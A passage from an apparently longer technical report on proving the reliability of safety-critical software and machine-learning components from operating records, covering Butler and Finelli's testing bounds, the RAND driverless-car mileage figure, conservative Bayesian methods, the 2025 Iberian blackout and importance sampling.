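A component that is better than the target can easily fail this test. If the true *p* is one in 20,000, half the target rate of one in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 demands without a failure is 22%. If a failure occurs, the auditor needs a longer record to support the claim.

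### Ten billion hours for flight software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), starts from a requirement that a system have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it would take three times as long in operation without a failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for one failure is still 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

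The statistician Bev Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours. This assumes that the auditor treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand. The probability of surviving a further *t* hours is then *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. For the probability of failure in the next 10 hours to be 10⁻⁹, *t*₀ has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's. Better evidence from before the system entered service would justify a more favourable starting assumption, but the claim would then depend mostly on that evidence.

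Both arguments concern what anyone can show before a system enters service. Littlewood points out that some systems have proved extremely reliable in use, and that civil aircraft have been as safe as engineers claimed beforehand.

### Why rarely used systems are easier to test

Butler and Finelli also worked out how testing time depends on how often a system receives an input. Suppose a system receives *K* inputs an hour and must have a probability of failure of at most *P* over a mission of *t* hours. The mission contains *Kt* inputs, so the probability of failure on each input can be at most about *P*/(*Kt*). At that limit, the expected number of tests before the first failure is the inverse, *Kt*/*P*. If each test takes time *R*, the expected test time is *RKt*/*P*. With *R* fixed at 0.1 seconds and the same 10⁻⁹ requirement for 10 hours, the expected test times are as follows.

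| Inputs to the system | Failure probability allowed per input | Expected test time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1 in 360 trillion | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1 in 600 billion | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 1 in 10 billion | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1 in 420 million | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 1 in 14 million | 16 days |

Testing is shorter for a system with fewer inputs because it has fewer chances to fail, so each input can carry a larger share of the permitted risk. The tester can also skip the idle time between inputs. Butler and Finelli thought the lower rows of the table were too optimistic, because systems with slow inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check every answer. A flight controller also needs at least ten inputs a second, so its designer cannot slow it below that rate.

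Protection systems, which act only when something has gone wrong, are easier to test than systems that run continuously. Suppose a power station needs an emergency shutdown once a year, and the system that triggers it fails on one demand in 10,000. It then fails when needed once in 10,000 years on average. An auditor could support that failure rate at 95% confidence by running 30,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure. To support a rate of one failure in 10,000 years for a continuous controller, the auditor would need 30,000 years of failure-free operation, or 30 years in a simulator running a thousand times faster than real time.

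The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had about 100,000 lines of code and an original target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the tests available for licensing were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands, so they could not support a direct reliability claim. Experts weighed them with the other evidence and accepted one failure in 1,000 demands, which proved sufficient when the safety case for the whole plant was re-examined. Engineers carried out extensive statistical testing only after licensing, so the regulator's decision rested on judgement even for this favourable kind of system.

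Some components must work continuously and also respond to rare events. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a household fuse, which must carry current all the time and break the circuit on the rare occasions when the current is too high. Automated emergency braking is similar. Testers can stage imminent crashes thousands of times, but a report on those tests alone doesn't cover false braking, which could happen at any moment on the road. To show that false braking happens less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer would need three million hours of driving without any.

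Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues for measuring reliability where possible. At the British defence ministry's science laboratory, where he worked, an automated system ran and checked 320 test cases a second on each processor core. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million demands at 99% confidence takes about 4.61 million tests, which one core could finish in four hours at that speed. Some control programs have so few possible inputs that a 32-core machine could try them all within a day.

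He wants a number because engineers otherwise invent one. He describes a system in which software and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has no backup. Suppose the mechanical part fails with probability 10⁻² and the third with 10⁻⁵. If engineers enter an absurdly low figure for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, the third part looks like the weak point. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the backed-up pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, and needs attention first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to prevent that mistake.

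Ashmore largely agrees with Butler and Finelli about continuous systems. He concedes that for software whose reliability is measured per hour, his 4.61 million tests would become 4.61 million hours, which he considers barely plausible. His approach suits a grid-screening network much better, because each outage is a separate demand and the full power-flow calculation gives the right answer. If that calculation took a tenth of a second, one core could check 4.61 million cases in just over five days. Vision software has no such reference calculation, so the number of cases matters less than the difficulty of establishing the right answer for each.

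### Why repairs do not shorten the wait

Developers usually fix the failures they find in testing, so a program's reliability tends to improve. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends the curve. It is meant to estimate the reliability of the latest version without testing that version for long.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values and extended it to the level needed to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement at ten inputs a second, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By this extrapolation, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take an expected 340,000 years at 0.1 seconds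 per test. For the other five programs, the expected time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli repeated the exercise for a system with one input a minute, a requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour and testing a thousand times faster than real time. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the requirement would still take 42 years for the first program, and between 19 and 66 years across all six. These figures assume that a line fitted to a few early repairs holds across many orders of magnitude. Nobody has grounds to believe this, but they granted it for the sake of argument. Even then the wait is long, because a bug that keeps a program just short of its target causes failures about as rarely as the target permits, and developers cannot repair it until they have seen it.

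Littlewood's data show the same diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability. In one command-and-control system, 6,380 seconds of testing brought the estimated mean time to the next failure to 289 seconds, a ratio of testing time to mean time of 22 to 1. By the 130th failure, the mean time had reached 1,054 seconds, but the ratio had grown to 70 to 1. Frequent faults tend to appear first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In a database of problems in large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

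A repair can also make a program less reliable, and the earlier record puts no limit on how much less. Littlewood's conservative approach treats the repaired program as new and counts only the failure-free operation since the last change. The case for this is even stronger after retraining a neural network. Whether any of a changed component's earlier operation can still count depends on evidence about what the change did.

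### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known use of the bound is in a study for the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) took the American road death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. Dividing 2.996 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. If a fleet drove this far without a death, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take 12.5 years, so only a large commercial fleet such as Waymo's could cover the distance quickly.

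The same method requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that a fleet matches human drivers' rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show that it matches their rate of reported crashes. A fleet that drives those distances will almost certainly have some crashes, even if it is much safer than human drivers, so the calculation has to allow for failures. One death, for instance, raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

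Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20% lower than theirs would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when the number of crashes is low. That objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes directly from the probability of no deaths at all.

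The figure depends on treating every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. Driverless Future, a commentary site, argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the distance to 291 million miles. The correction is fair, because deaths in the same crash are not independent, but it changes little. The benchmark matters more. It is the American death rate for all vehicles, including motorcycles, on all roads, and it changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), a reply to the study on a mailing list for safety engineers, adds that the test miles must cover the same range of conditions, with the same frequency, as human driving. A fleet that stays off icy roads has to meet the death rate of people driving on dry roads.

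*Driving to Safety* also leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. A December 2025 message on the same list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls this unrealistic because nobody would build a self-driving car without taking many precautions first. Its author still values calculations that assume ideal conditions, because some companies claim more safety than their records could support even under those conditions.

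### When the premises fail

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future demands must follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode, and stops doing its normal job, when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's record leaves this mode out because maintenance does not count as operation. If a customer's system occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail repeatedly despite a failure-free record on almost identical demands.

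The earlier example of heavy solar export shows how a change in the mix of demands weakens the bound. If 300 of a screening network's 30,000 failure-free demands came from such hours, the bound for those hours alone would be 3/300, or one failure in 100. If those hours then grew from 1% to 10% of demands, the record could no longer rule out an overall failure probability of one in 1,000, ten times the old bound.

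Conditions that never varied during the record are harder to notice. One developer had tried to keep its software from depending on satellite positioning and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good signal could not have revealed the dependence.

Demands in a control room are far from independent. A screening network that checks 177 outages every 15 minutes meets 30,000 demands in less than two days, but these demands come from only about 170 states of the grid, each almost the same as the one before. If the network's failures depend mainly on the state of the grid, the auditor has at most 170 trials, and the bound is about one state in 57 instead of one demand in 10,000. An auditor should therefore check how many distinct conditions a record covers before counting its demands.

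Software that has memory raises a related problem, because the simple calculation assumes that each output depends only on the current input, or that the software resets between demands. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a customer with about 10⁸ failure-free hours on an operating system, far more than the formula requires. The system carries information forward from start-up to shut-down, so one whole run counts as a single input, and no run is likely to repeat exactly. They could not see how anyone would show that future runs follow the same distribution as past ones. Driving software that tracks other road users raises the same difficulty.

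The bound also applies only to the version that produced the record. If the hundred cars in Kalra and Paddock's example received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 164 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate.

Lastly, somebody has to notice every failure. If people notice each failure with probability *r*, independently of the others, a record with no observed failures limits *rp* to 3/*n*, so the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*rn*). A bank that notices one missed fraud in ten needs ten times as many payments to support the same claim. A bank almost never learns that it refused a loan to somebody who would have repaid, so *r* is practically zero for that mistake, and a record of refusals with no known mistakes supports no bound, however long it is.

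### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that both countries lost all of their load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. The official investigation panel, made up of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, published its final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as the most severe on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

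The panel found no single root cause. That morning, operators had damped oscillations on the grid in ways that also reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage. Many renewable generators ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and conventional plants gave less voltage support than the system needed. Operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was connected. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves. Three groups of generators totalling about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect.

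In its statement on the report, ENTSO-E (2026) lists the causes as oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing regulation practices, generator disconnections and uneven stabilisation. Neither the statement nor the briefing names an AI system among the causes. The case is still relevant to learned components because it shows that a long operating record can establish little about a mechanism that has not yet operated.

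Suppose an auditor in early 2025 had 50 years of records without an overvoltage blackout. The bound would be 3/50, or 0.06 a year, so the records could not have ruled out one such blackout every 17 years. Even this bound is too optimistic because it assumes that the risk stayed constant. Decades when conventional plants supplied most of the power are weak evidence about a grid with many renewable generators that do not respond to voltage. A neural network trained only on these records would have had no example of an overvoltage blackout, and a test set drawn from the same records would not have shown whether it could handle one.

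The automatic defence plans had the same limitation. They disconnect customers to restore the balance when generation is lost, and they activated in both countries. But they could not stop an overvoltage collapse, because shedding load relieves the lines and tends to raise the voltage further. Their past successes after ordinary losses of generation were no evidence of how they would perform in such a collapse. The panel recommends modernising the plans to handle fast voltage changes, but the revised plans will enter service with no operating record against this kind of event.

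## Combining an operating record with earlier evidence

Before a component is installed in a control room or a car, its developers have tested it and reviewers have examined its design. Similar components may also have been in service for years. The 3/*n* bound leaves out this evidence, but Bayesian inference can include it. The auditor uses the evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate before operation begins, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as the operating record grows.

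"Confidence" means different things in the two methods. With the 3/*n* bound, 95% confidence means that a component worse than the bound would pass less than 5% of the time. In Bayesian inference, it means a 95% probability that the component meets the bound. An operating record alone cannot provide this probability, because the calculation has to start from a prior probability.

### Where prior confidence comes from

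A full prior distribution gives a probability for every range of failure rates, and nobody has evidence detailed enough to support one. Statisticians often pick a standard curve that looks plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that such a curve adds assumptions the auditor cannot justify. A lot of data would outweigh these assumptions, but when the record contains one failure or none, they largely determine the result.

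An auditor can more easily defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence level on the fraction of similarly built and verified systems that proved as good as expected after long use. If 29 comparable systems had all met their targets, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems do. To say the same of at least 99% of such systems, the auditor would need 299 that had all met their targets. Few learned components have even 29 comparable predecessors with known long-term records.

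Prior confidence can also come from the rest of the system. Many driverless cars have a separate safety subsystem that can stop the car safely. This subsystem may need no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Confidence in the whole car may then depend more on this subsystem than on the neural networks.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to obtain a starting figure for the learned component. The method estimates how often a classifier gives wrong answers within small regions of its input space, then weights each region by how often its inputs occur in use (the operational profile). The result is the probability of misclassification on a random input. An error in the operational profile may distort both this starting figure and the auditor's reading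 of the later record.

### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only statements that an auditor can defend, such as "90% confidence that the rate is below the target". Infinitely many full priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after accounting for the operating record. If that confidence is high enough, the auditor doesn't have to defend a particular prior.

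Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, published the version of the theorem that allows for failures in the record. Let *X* be the unknown probability of a fatal crash per mile. The auditor states two beliefs. One is that *X* is at most an engineering goal ε, with probability θ. The other is that *X* cannot be lower than some tiny value, because tyres and engines occasionally fail whatever the software does. The claim to support is that *X* is at most *p*, where *p* is larger than ε. After *n* miles with *k* fatal crashes, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on two values. It gives θ to a value *x*₁ that meets the goal, and 1 − θ to a value *x*₃ that breaks the claim. The confidence in the claim is then

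θ*x*₁ᵏ(1 − *x*₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θ*x*₁ᵏ(1 − *x*₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)*x*₃ᵏ(1 − *x*₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

When there are no crashes, *x*₁ equals ε and *x*₃ lies just above *p*. The good car is then only as good as its developers intended, and the bad car is barely bad enough to break the claim, so a clean record does as little as possible to tell them apart. The formula becomes

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, supposing that a company aims for a rate 100 times lower. The table shows how many miles without a fatal crash would support 95% confidence that its cars match human drivers. The first and third rows are their results, and the other two follow from the same formula.

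| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

With even odds beforehand, the required distance is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Prior confidence of 90% cuts that distance by three-quarters, but the company would need to justify 90% confidence in a rate of about one death in 9 billion miles, which no test fleet could demonstrate by driving. An auditor who starts at 95% needs no road evidence, as the last row shows. Zhao and colleagues say that how to support such strong beliefs still requires investigation.

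The method is easier to use for modest targets. For a farm vehicle in a restricted area, the goal might be one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim one in 1,000. If the auditor is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 for the zero-failure bound. No amount of driving in either example can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the auditor has stated no belief about rates below it.

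One fatal crash changes the calculation greatly. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. The least favourable death rate for the good car is now the lowest one allowed, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a car that good would almost never kill anyone, and a death is therefore strong evidence that the car is not that good. If the auditor could justify a lower limit of 10⁻¹² instead, about 2.2 billion miles would be enough. The mileage required after a death therefore depends on this lower limit, which hardly anyone would have thought worth discussing beforehand.

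Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a prior curve chosen for convenience can affect a result unnoticed. They calculate how many failure-free demands would support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only two facts from that prior, the probabilities it gives to failure rates below one in a million and below one in 10,000, and take the least favourable distribution that fits them. The answer rises to 46,861, so the rest of the uniform curve's shape had cut the required testing by about nine-tenths. The least favourable distribution puts nearly all the remaining probability at about one failure in 4,200 demands, which is low enough for a system to pass a long test but high enough to threaten the next 46 demands.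 If one failure occurs, the totals are 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the least favourable distribution.

### Confidence that a component has no faults

The engineering goal can also be zero failures. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that this goal explains how certifiers approve aircraft software. The standard they discuss, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, and 26 for the much less critical Level D. Most of the work is examining requirements and code, which doesn't produce a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues propose that the extra work for Level A makes certifiers more confident that the software has no faults of the relevant kind.

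If θ is an auditor's confidence that software is fault-free and *p* is the probability that a faulty version fails on a given demand, the chance of surviving *n* demands is θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *n* grows, but never below θ. An auditor who is 99% confident can therefore predict at least a 99% chance of no failure over any period, including the lifetimes of all aircraft of one type.

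Operation without failure raises the confidence further. After *r* successes, Bayes' rule gives

P(fault-free | *r* successes) = θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ʳ].

With θ = 0.5, *p* = 10⁻⁴ and *r* = 10,000, this is about 73%. But the auditor has no particular reason to think a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 demands. If it would fail once in 100,000, the same record raises the confidence only to 52.5%, and if once in a million, to 50.2%. In the least favourable case, the fault is triggered so rarely that 10,000 successes are almost no evidence against it, and the auditor's confidence barely rises above the original 50%.

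Predictions about future operation are more reliable, because a fault that rare is also unlikely to cause a failure soon. The chance of no failure in the next 10,000 demands is at least 83%, even under the least favourable assumption, which is that any fault causes a failure about once in 11,300 demands. Littlewood's calculation, which included no belief that the system was fault-free, gave only 50% for a system that had already survived 10,000 demands. For the next 100,000 demands, the lower bound falls to about 60%.

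The least favourable alternative depends on the question. It is a vanishingly small failure rate when the auditor asks whether the component is fault-free, a rate of one in 11,300 when the question is about the next 10,000 demands, and the bound itself when the claim is that the failure rate is below a bound. Zhao and colleagues show that an auditor who reuses the least favourable alternative from one question to answer another will get an answer that is too optimistic.

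All this depends on the software possibly being free of faults. That may be possible for a simple shutdown system with a complete specification. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, reject the possibility for driving software because it relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point to large tests of pedestrian detectors in which even the best systems kept making errors. They expect some error to remain because a classifier approximates an unknown function from limited examples and imperfect sensors.

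These are good reasons to set θ at or near zero for any component that interprets images. An auditor might still have substantial confidence that a grid-screening network has no fault of one specific kind, especially if a mathematical proof covers part of its domain. For a whole learned component, the auditor should replace "no faults" with "a failure rate of at most ε". The guaranteed chance of survival then no longer levels off at θ, because even a good component will fail eventually.

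### When a longer record lowers confidence

The formulas so far assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao's model lets the auditor express doubt about this assumption. It has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure immediately after a failure. If the second is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The auditor states how probable such clustering is, and the method again finds the least favourable prior.

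Suppose an auditor is 75% confident that a component fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The auditor also thinks there is a 1% chance that outcomes cluster. The least favourable prior puts this 1% on a component that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands and whose outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that after one success it always succeeds. A long run of successes is no evidence against such a component. After 50,000 demands without failure, confidence in the claim is 97.5%. After 500,000 it is down to about 34%, and after a million to 0.3%.

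The fall occurs because a component that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about ten times in a million. A record with no failures therefore becomes harder to explain by the failure rate in the stated goal than by tests that could never have exposed a failure. According to Salako and Zhao, this can happen in practice if the test cases are all easy or if whatever checks the answers misses failures. The test cases could all be easy in a control room that screens nearly the same grid state thousands of times.

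A suspiciously clean record could also mean that the component is much better than the goal. The method ignores this possibility only because the auditor has stated no belief in any lower failure rate. If the same auditor were 75% confident that the component had no faults, confidence in the claim would settle at about 98.7%. The result is therefore a warning about thin prior evidence, not a reason to stop a test early. An auditor who sees such a record should check that the tests were varied and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

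Even a slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound on a component's failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a component passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the auditor can be 99% confident that it fails fewer than 4.7 times in 100,000 demands. If there is a 0.35% chance that outcomes cluster, the bound rises to one failure in ten demands, which is over 2,000 times worse. The example also assumes that the component cannot be fault-free, which is normally true of learned components.

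A few failures can help in the long run because they rule out perfect correlation. Enough later successes can then bring confidence close to certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successes required.

### Records that omit the type of failure

Operating logs often record that a component failed but not how it failed. In a 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a driverless car's monitor, which allows or blocks each planned movement. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe movement (a false alarm) or allowing a dangerous one (a miss). Their auditor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor makes at most about one wrong decision in 9 billion, and believes that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵.

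As long as the record is free of failures, it makes no difference whether the log gives the type of each failure. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough to justify 95% confidence in some bound, and then fails once. Restoring the 95% takes about 10 billion further correct decisions if the log omits the failure's type, but about 10 trillion if the log includes it. For 10,000 cars driving without a break and each making ten decisions a second, that means 28 hours in the first case and just over three years in the second. If the auditor can set a lower limit only on the total failure rate, and not on the rate of each type, no number of further correct decisions restores the confidence.

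A more detailed record can leave the auditor less confident in a monitor. The auditor believes that a good monitor fails very rarely, but has specified little about how it fails. Perhaps nearly all of a good monitor's failures would be misses, in which case a single false alarm would be strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. If the log records only "failure", the event could have been a miss, and the monitor could still plausibly be good. The auditor who used the vaguer record chose the least favourable prior and still reached a conclusion that was too optimistic, because that prior guarantees a cautious conclusion only with respect to the evidence used in the calculation.

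Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, for example, there might have been two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. The huge numbers come from an extreme target and should not be read as typical, but the same problem can affect any record that combines different failures. A bank has this problem if it logs "wrong decisions" without separating missed fraud from blocked honest payments, as does a control room that counts false alarms and missed overloads together. Recording the type of each failure when it happens is much easier than reconstructing it later. Salako and Muhammad also want each entry to include the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions.

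### Widening use in stages

An aircraft maker might complete 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type can make tens of millions of flights in service. The test flights cannot show that so many later flights will be free of software failures. Rushby and colleagues argue that the tests do not have to show this, because the certifier initially needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. They call this bootstrapping and offer it as an explanation of current practice, though certifiers have yet to confirm that explanation.

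The earlier formula shows how large a stage can be. With 90% confidence that the software is fault-free and 1,000 flights without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 is at least 97.4%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty version. If those flights are also free of failures, the same minimum chance applies to the next 2,000. Sixteen doublings would take the total from 1,000 to about 65 million flights. A maker that expanded the record by a tenth at each stage would have at least a 99.6% chance of completing each stage without a failure, but would need about seven stages to double the record.

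Staging makes a fault more likely to appear while few people are exposed, though it does not make the component safer. This benefit depends on the operator noticing the failure and stopping the expansion. Salako and Muhammad describe later work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that applies the idea to driverless cars, with a guaranteed chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period.

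Each stage also assumes that the software stays the same and faces similar demands. A taxi company that retrains its driving software every month, or expands to a snowier city, cannot simply add the new miles to the old.

### Carrying evidence to a new version

Zhao and colleagues extended their method to changes of this kind. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatal crash, which justifies 95% confidence that it matches human drivers, and version B then replaces it. The auditor states a confidence φ that B's fatality rate is no worse than A's. The auditor's other beliefs are the same as before, including 90% prior confidence that A is 100 times safer than a human driver. Version B then has to drive the following distances without a fatal crash to support the same claim.

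| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If B is certainly no worse than A, A's miles count in full. If there is a 1% chance that B is worse, B must drive over a quarter of the original distance again. If the chance is 20%, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did. A longer record for A cannot solve this, because it gives no information about the chance that the update made things worse. By the same formula, B would need over 150 million miles even if A had driven billions.

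An auditor could instead ignore version A and assess B from scratch, which takes 69 million miles if the auditor has 90% prior confidence in B itself. The two approaches take the same number of miles when φ is about 95%. Below that, starting again takes fewer, but only if the auditor can justify the 90% for B without relying on A. Much of the evidence for A, such as tests of the old network, may no longer apply after retraining. Evidence about an unchanged safety subsystem is more likely to still apply, though a retrained network may make different mistakes for the subsystem to catch.

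For a grid-screening network, the problem can be nearly trivial. If the goal is one failure in a million demands and the claim is one in 10,000, an auditor needs about 7,500 independent test cases, in place of the 69 million miles needed for the fatality rates. If the full power-flow calculation takes a tenth of a second, the auditor can check all the cases in 13 minutes. Testing a retrained network again is easier than debating whether it is "no worse". That premise matters for driving software and credit models, where new evidence arrives slowly.

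A record of steady improvement is poor evidence that a system is safe. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, which occur when a human driver takes over from the software. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests but advised against using them to judge safety. An update can make a system worse even when the long-term trend is good, and a forecast cannot reflect this until the next failure occurs. The number of disengagements also depends on the human drivers, who may intervene needlessly or overlook a danger. As the software improves, drivers may pay less attention and fail more often to intervene when they should.

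Better support would come from testing the new version before release, on a library of earlier failures and in accelerated simulation. Developers might also restrict retraining so that it cannot alter certain behaviour. According to Zhao and colleagues, a sound argument that every update improves safety is "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a repair, it is stricter to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair achieved nothing than to discard the record and restart the test. With the uniform prior from their example, a component that failed on its 1,000th demand would need 4,602 more demands to pass if the count restarted, and 8,229 more if the failure stayed in the record. Neither rule allows for a repair that made the component worse, so the auditor still needs evidence about the repair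 itself.

### When conditions change around the component

A component can become less reliable without an update if its operating conditions change. The method for versions A and B also covers one car in two cities, where φ is the confidence that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, which is 10% in the example, the guaranteed confidence is zero, however far the car drives in the second city. The auditor would need fresh prior evidence about the second city before any record there could help.

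Suppose a bank trained a credit model while interest rates were low. Of the loans the model approves, 2% end in default when the applicant has small debts and 10% when the applicant has large debts. If one borrower in ten has large debts, the overall default rate is 2.8%. Interest rates then rise, and four borrowers in ten have large debts. The overall rate becomes 5.2%, although the model performs as before within each group. The bank can calculate this change from its old record if it kept the groups separate.

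Higher interest rates may also make a borrower with the same income and debts more likely to default. The 2% and 10% are then out of date as well, and no recalculation from the old record can correct them. Monitoring the mix of applicants would reveal a change in that mix within weeks but could completely miss a change in their risk of default. If the bank grants 5,000 loans a month and defaults take a year to appear, it will have made 60,000 loans under the new conditions before it sees the first month's results.

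## Simulated tests for rare failures

An operating record grows only as fast as real demands arrive, and most of them are easy. In a simulator, the auditor chooses the situations the component faces, so one that a control room meets once a decade can be repeated a thousand times in an afternoon. The component therefore fails far more often in the test than it would in real operation, but the auditor can correct for this mathematically. The corrected failure rate is only as accurate as the simulator, and it is wrong if the test left out a kind of situation in which the component fails.

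### Importance sampling

If test cases come at random from the operational profile, a failure with a probability of one in a million takes about a million cases to appear once. Importance sampling draws the cases from a different distribution, one that favours danger. Let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of case *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its frequency in the test. The auditor runs *N* cases drawn from *q*, gives each failure a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), adds up the weights and divides by *N*. In the notation of *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), slightly simplified, the estimate is

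(1/*N*) Σ *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*), summed over the cases that failed.

If the screening network makes an error on one demand in 100 during heavy solar export, and those hours make up 1% of real demands, an auditor would expect one failure in 10,000 cases drawn at random. If half the cases come from those hours, the auditor would expect 50 failures. The auditor gives each failure a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, because those hours are 50 times as common in the test as in reality. The weights add up to 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of one failure in 10,000 demands. The statistical error is about 14%. A test using random cases would need about 500,000 of them to be as precise.

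Now suppose the network has a second fault, which makes it fail on one in 1,000 demands on nights when lines are out for maintenance. Those nights supply 10% of demands, so the fault adds one in 10,000 to the failure probability, making the true figure double the estimate. If the auditor left those nights out because loads are low, *q* is zero there. The estimated error is still a reassuring 14%, and the estimate stays at one in 10,000 however many cases the auditor runs.

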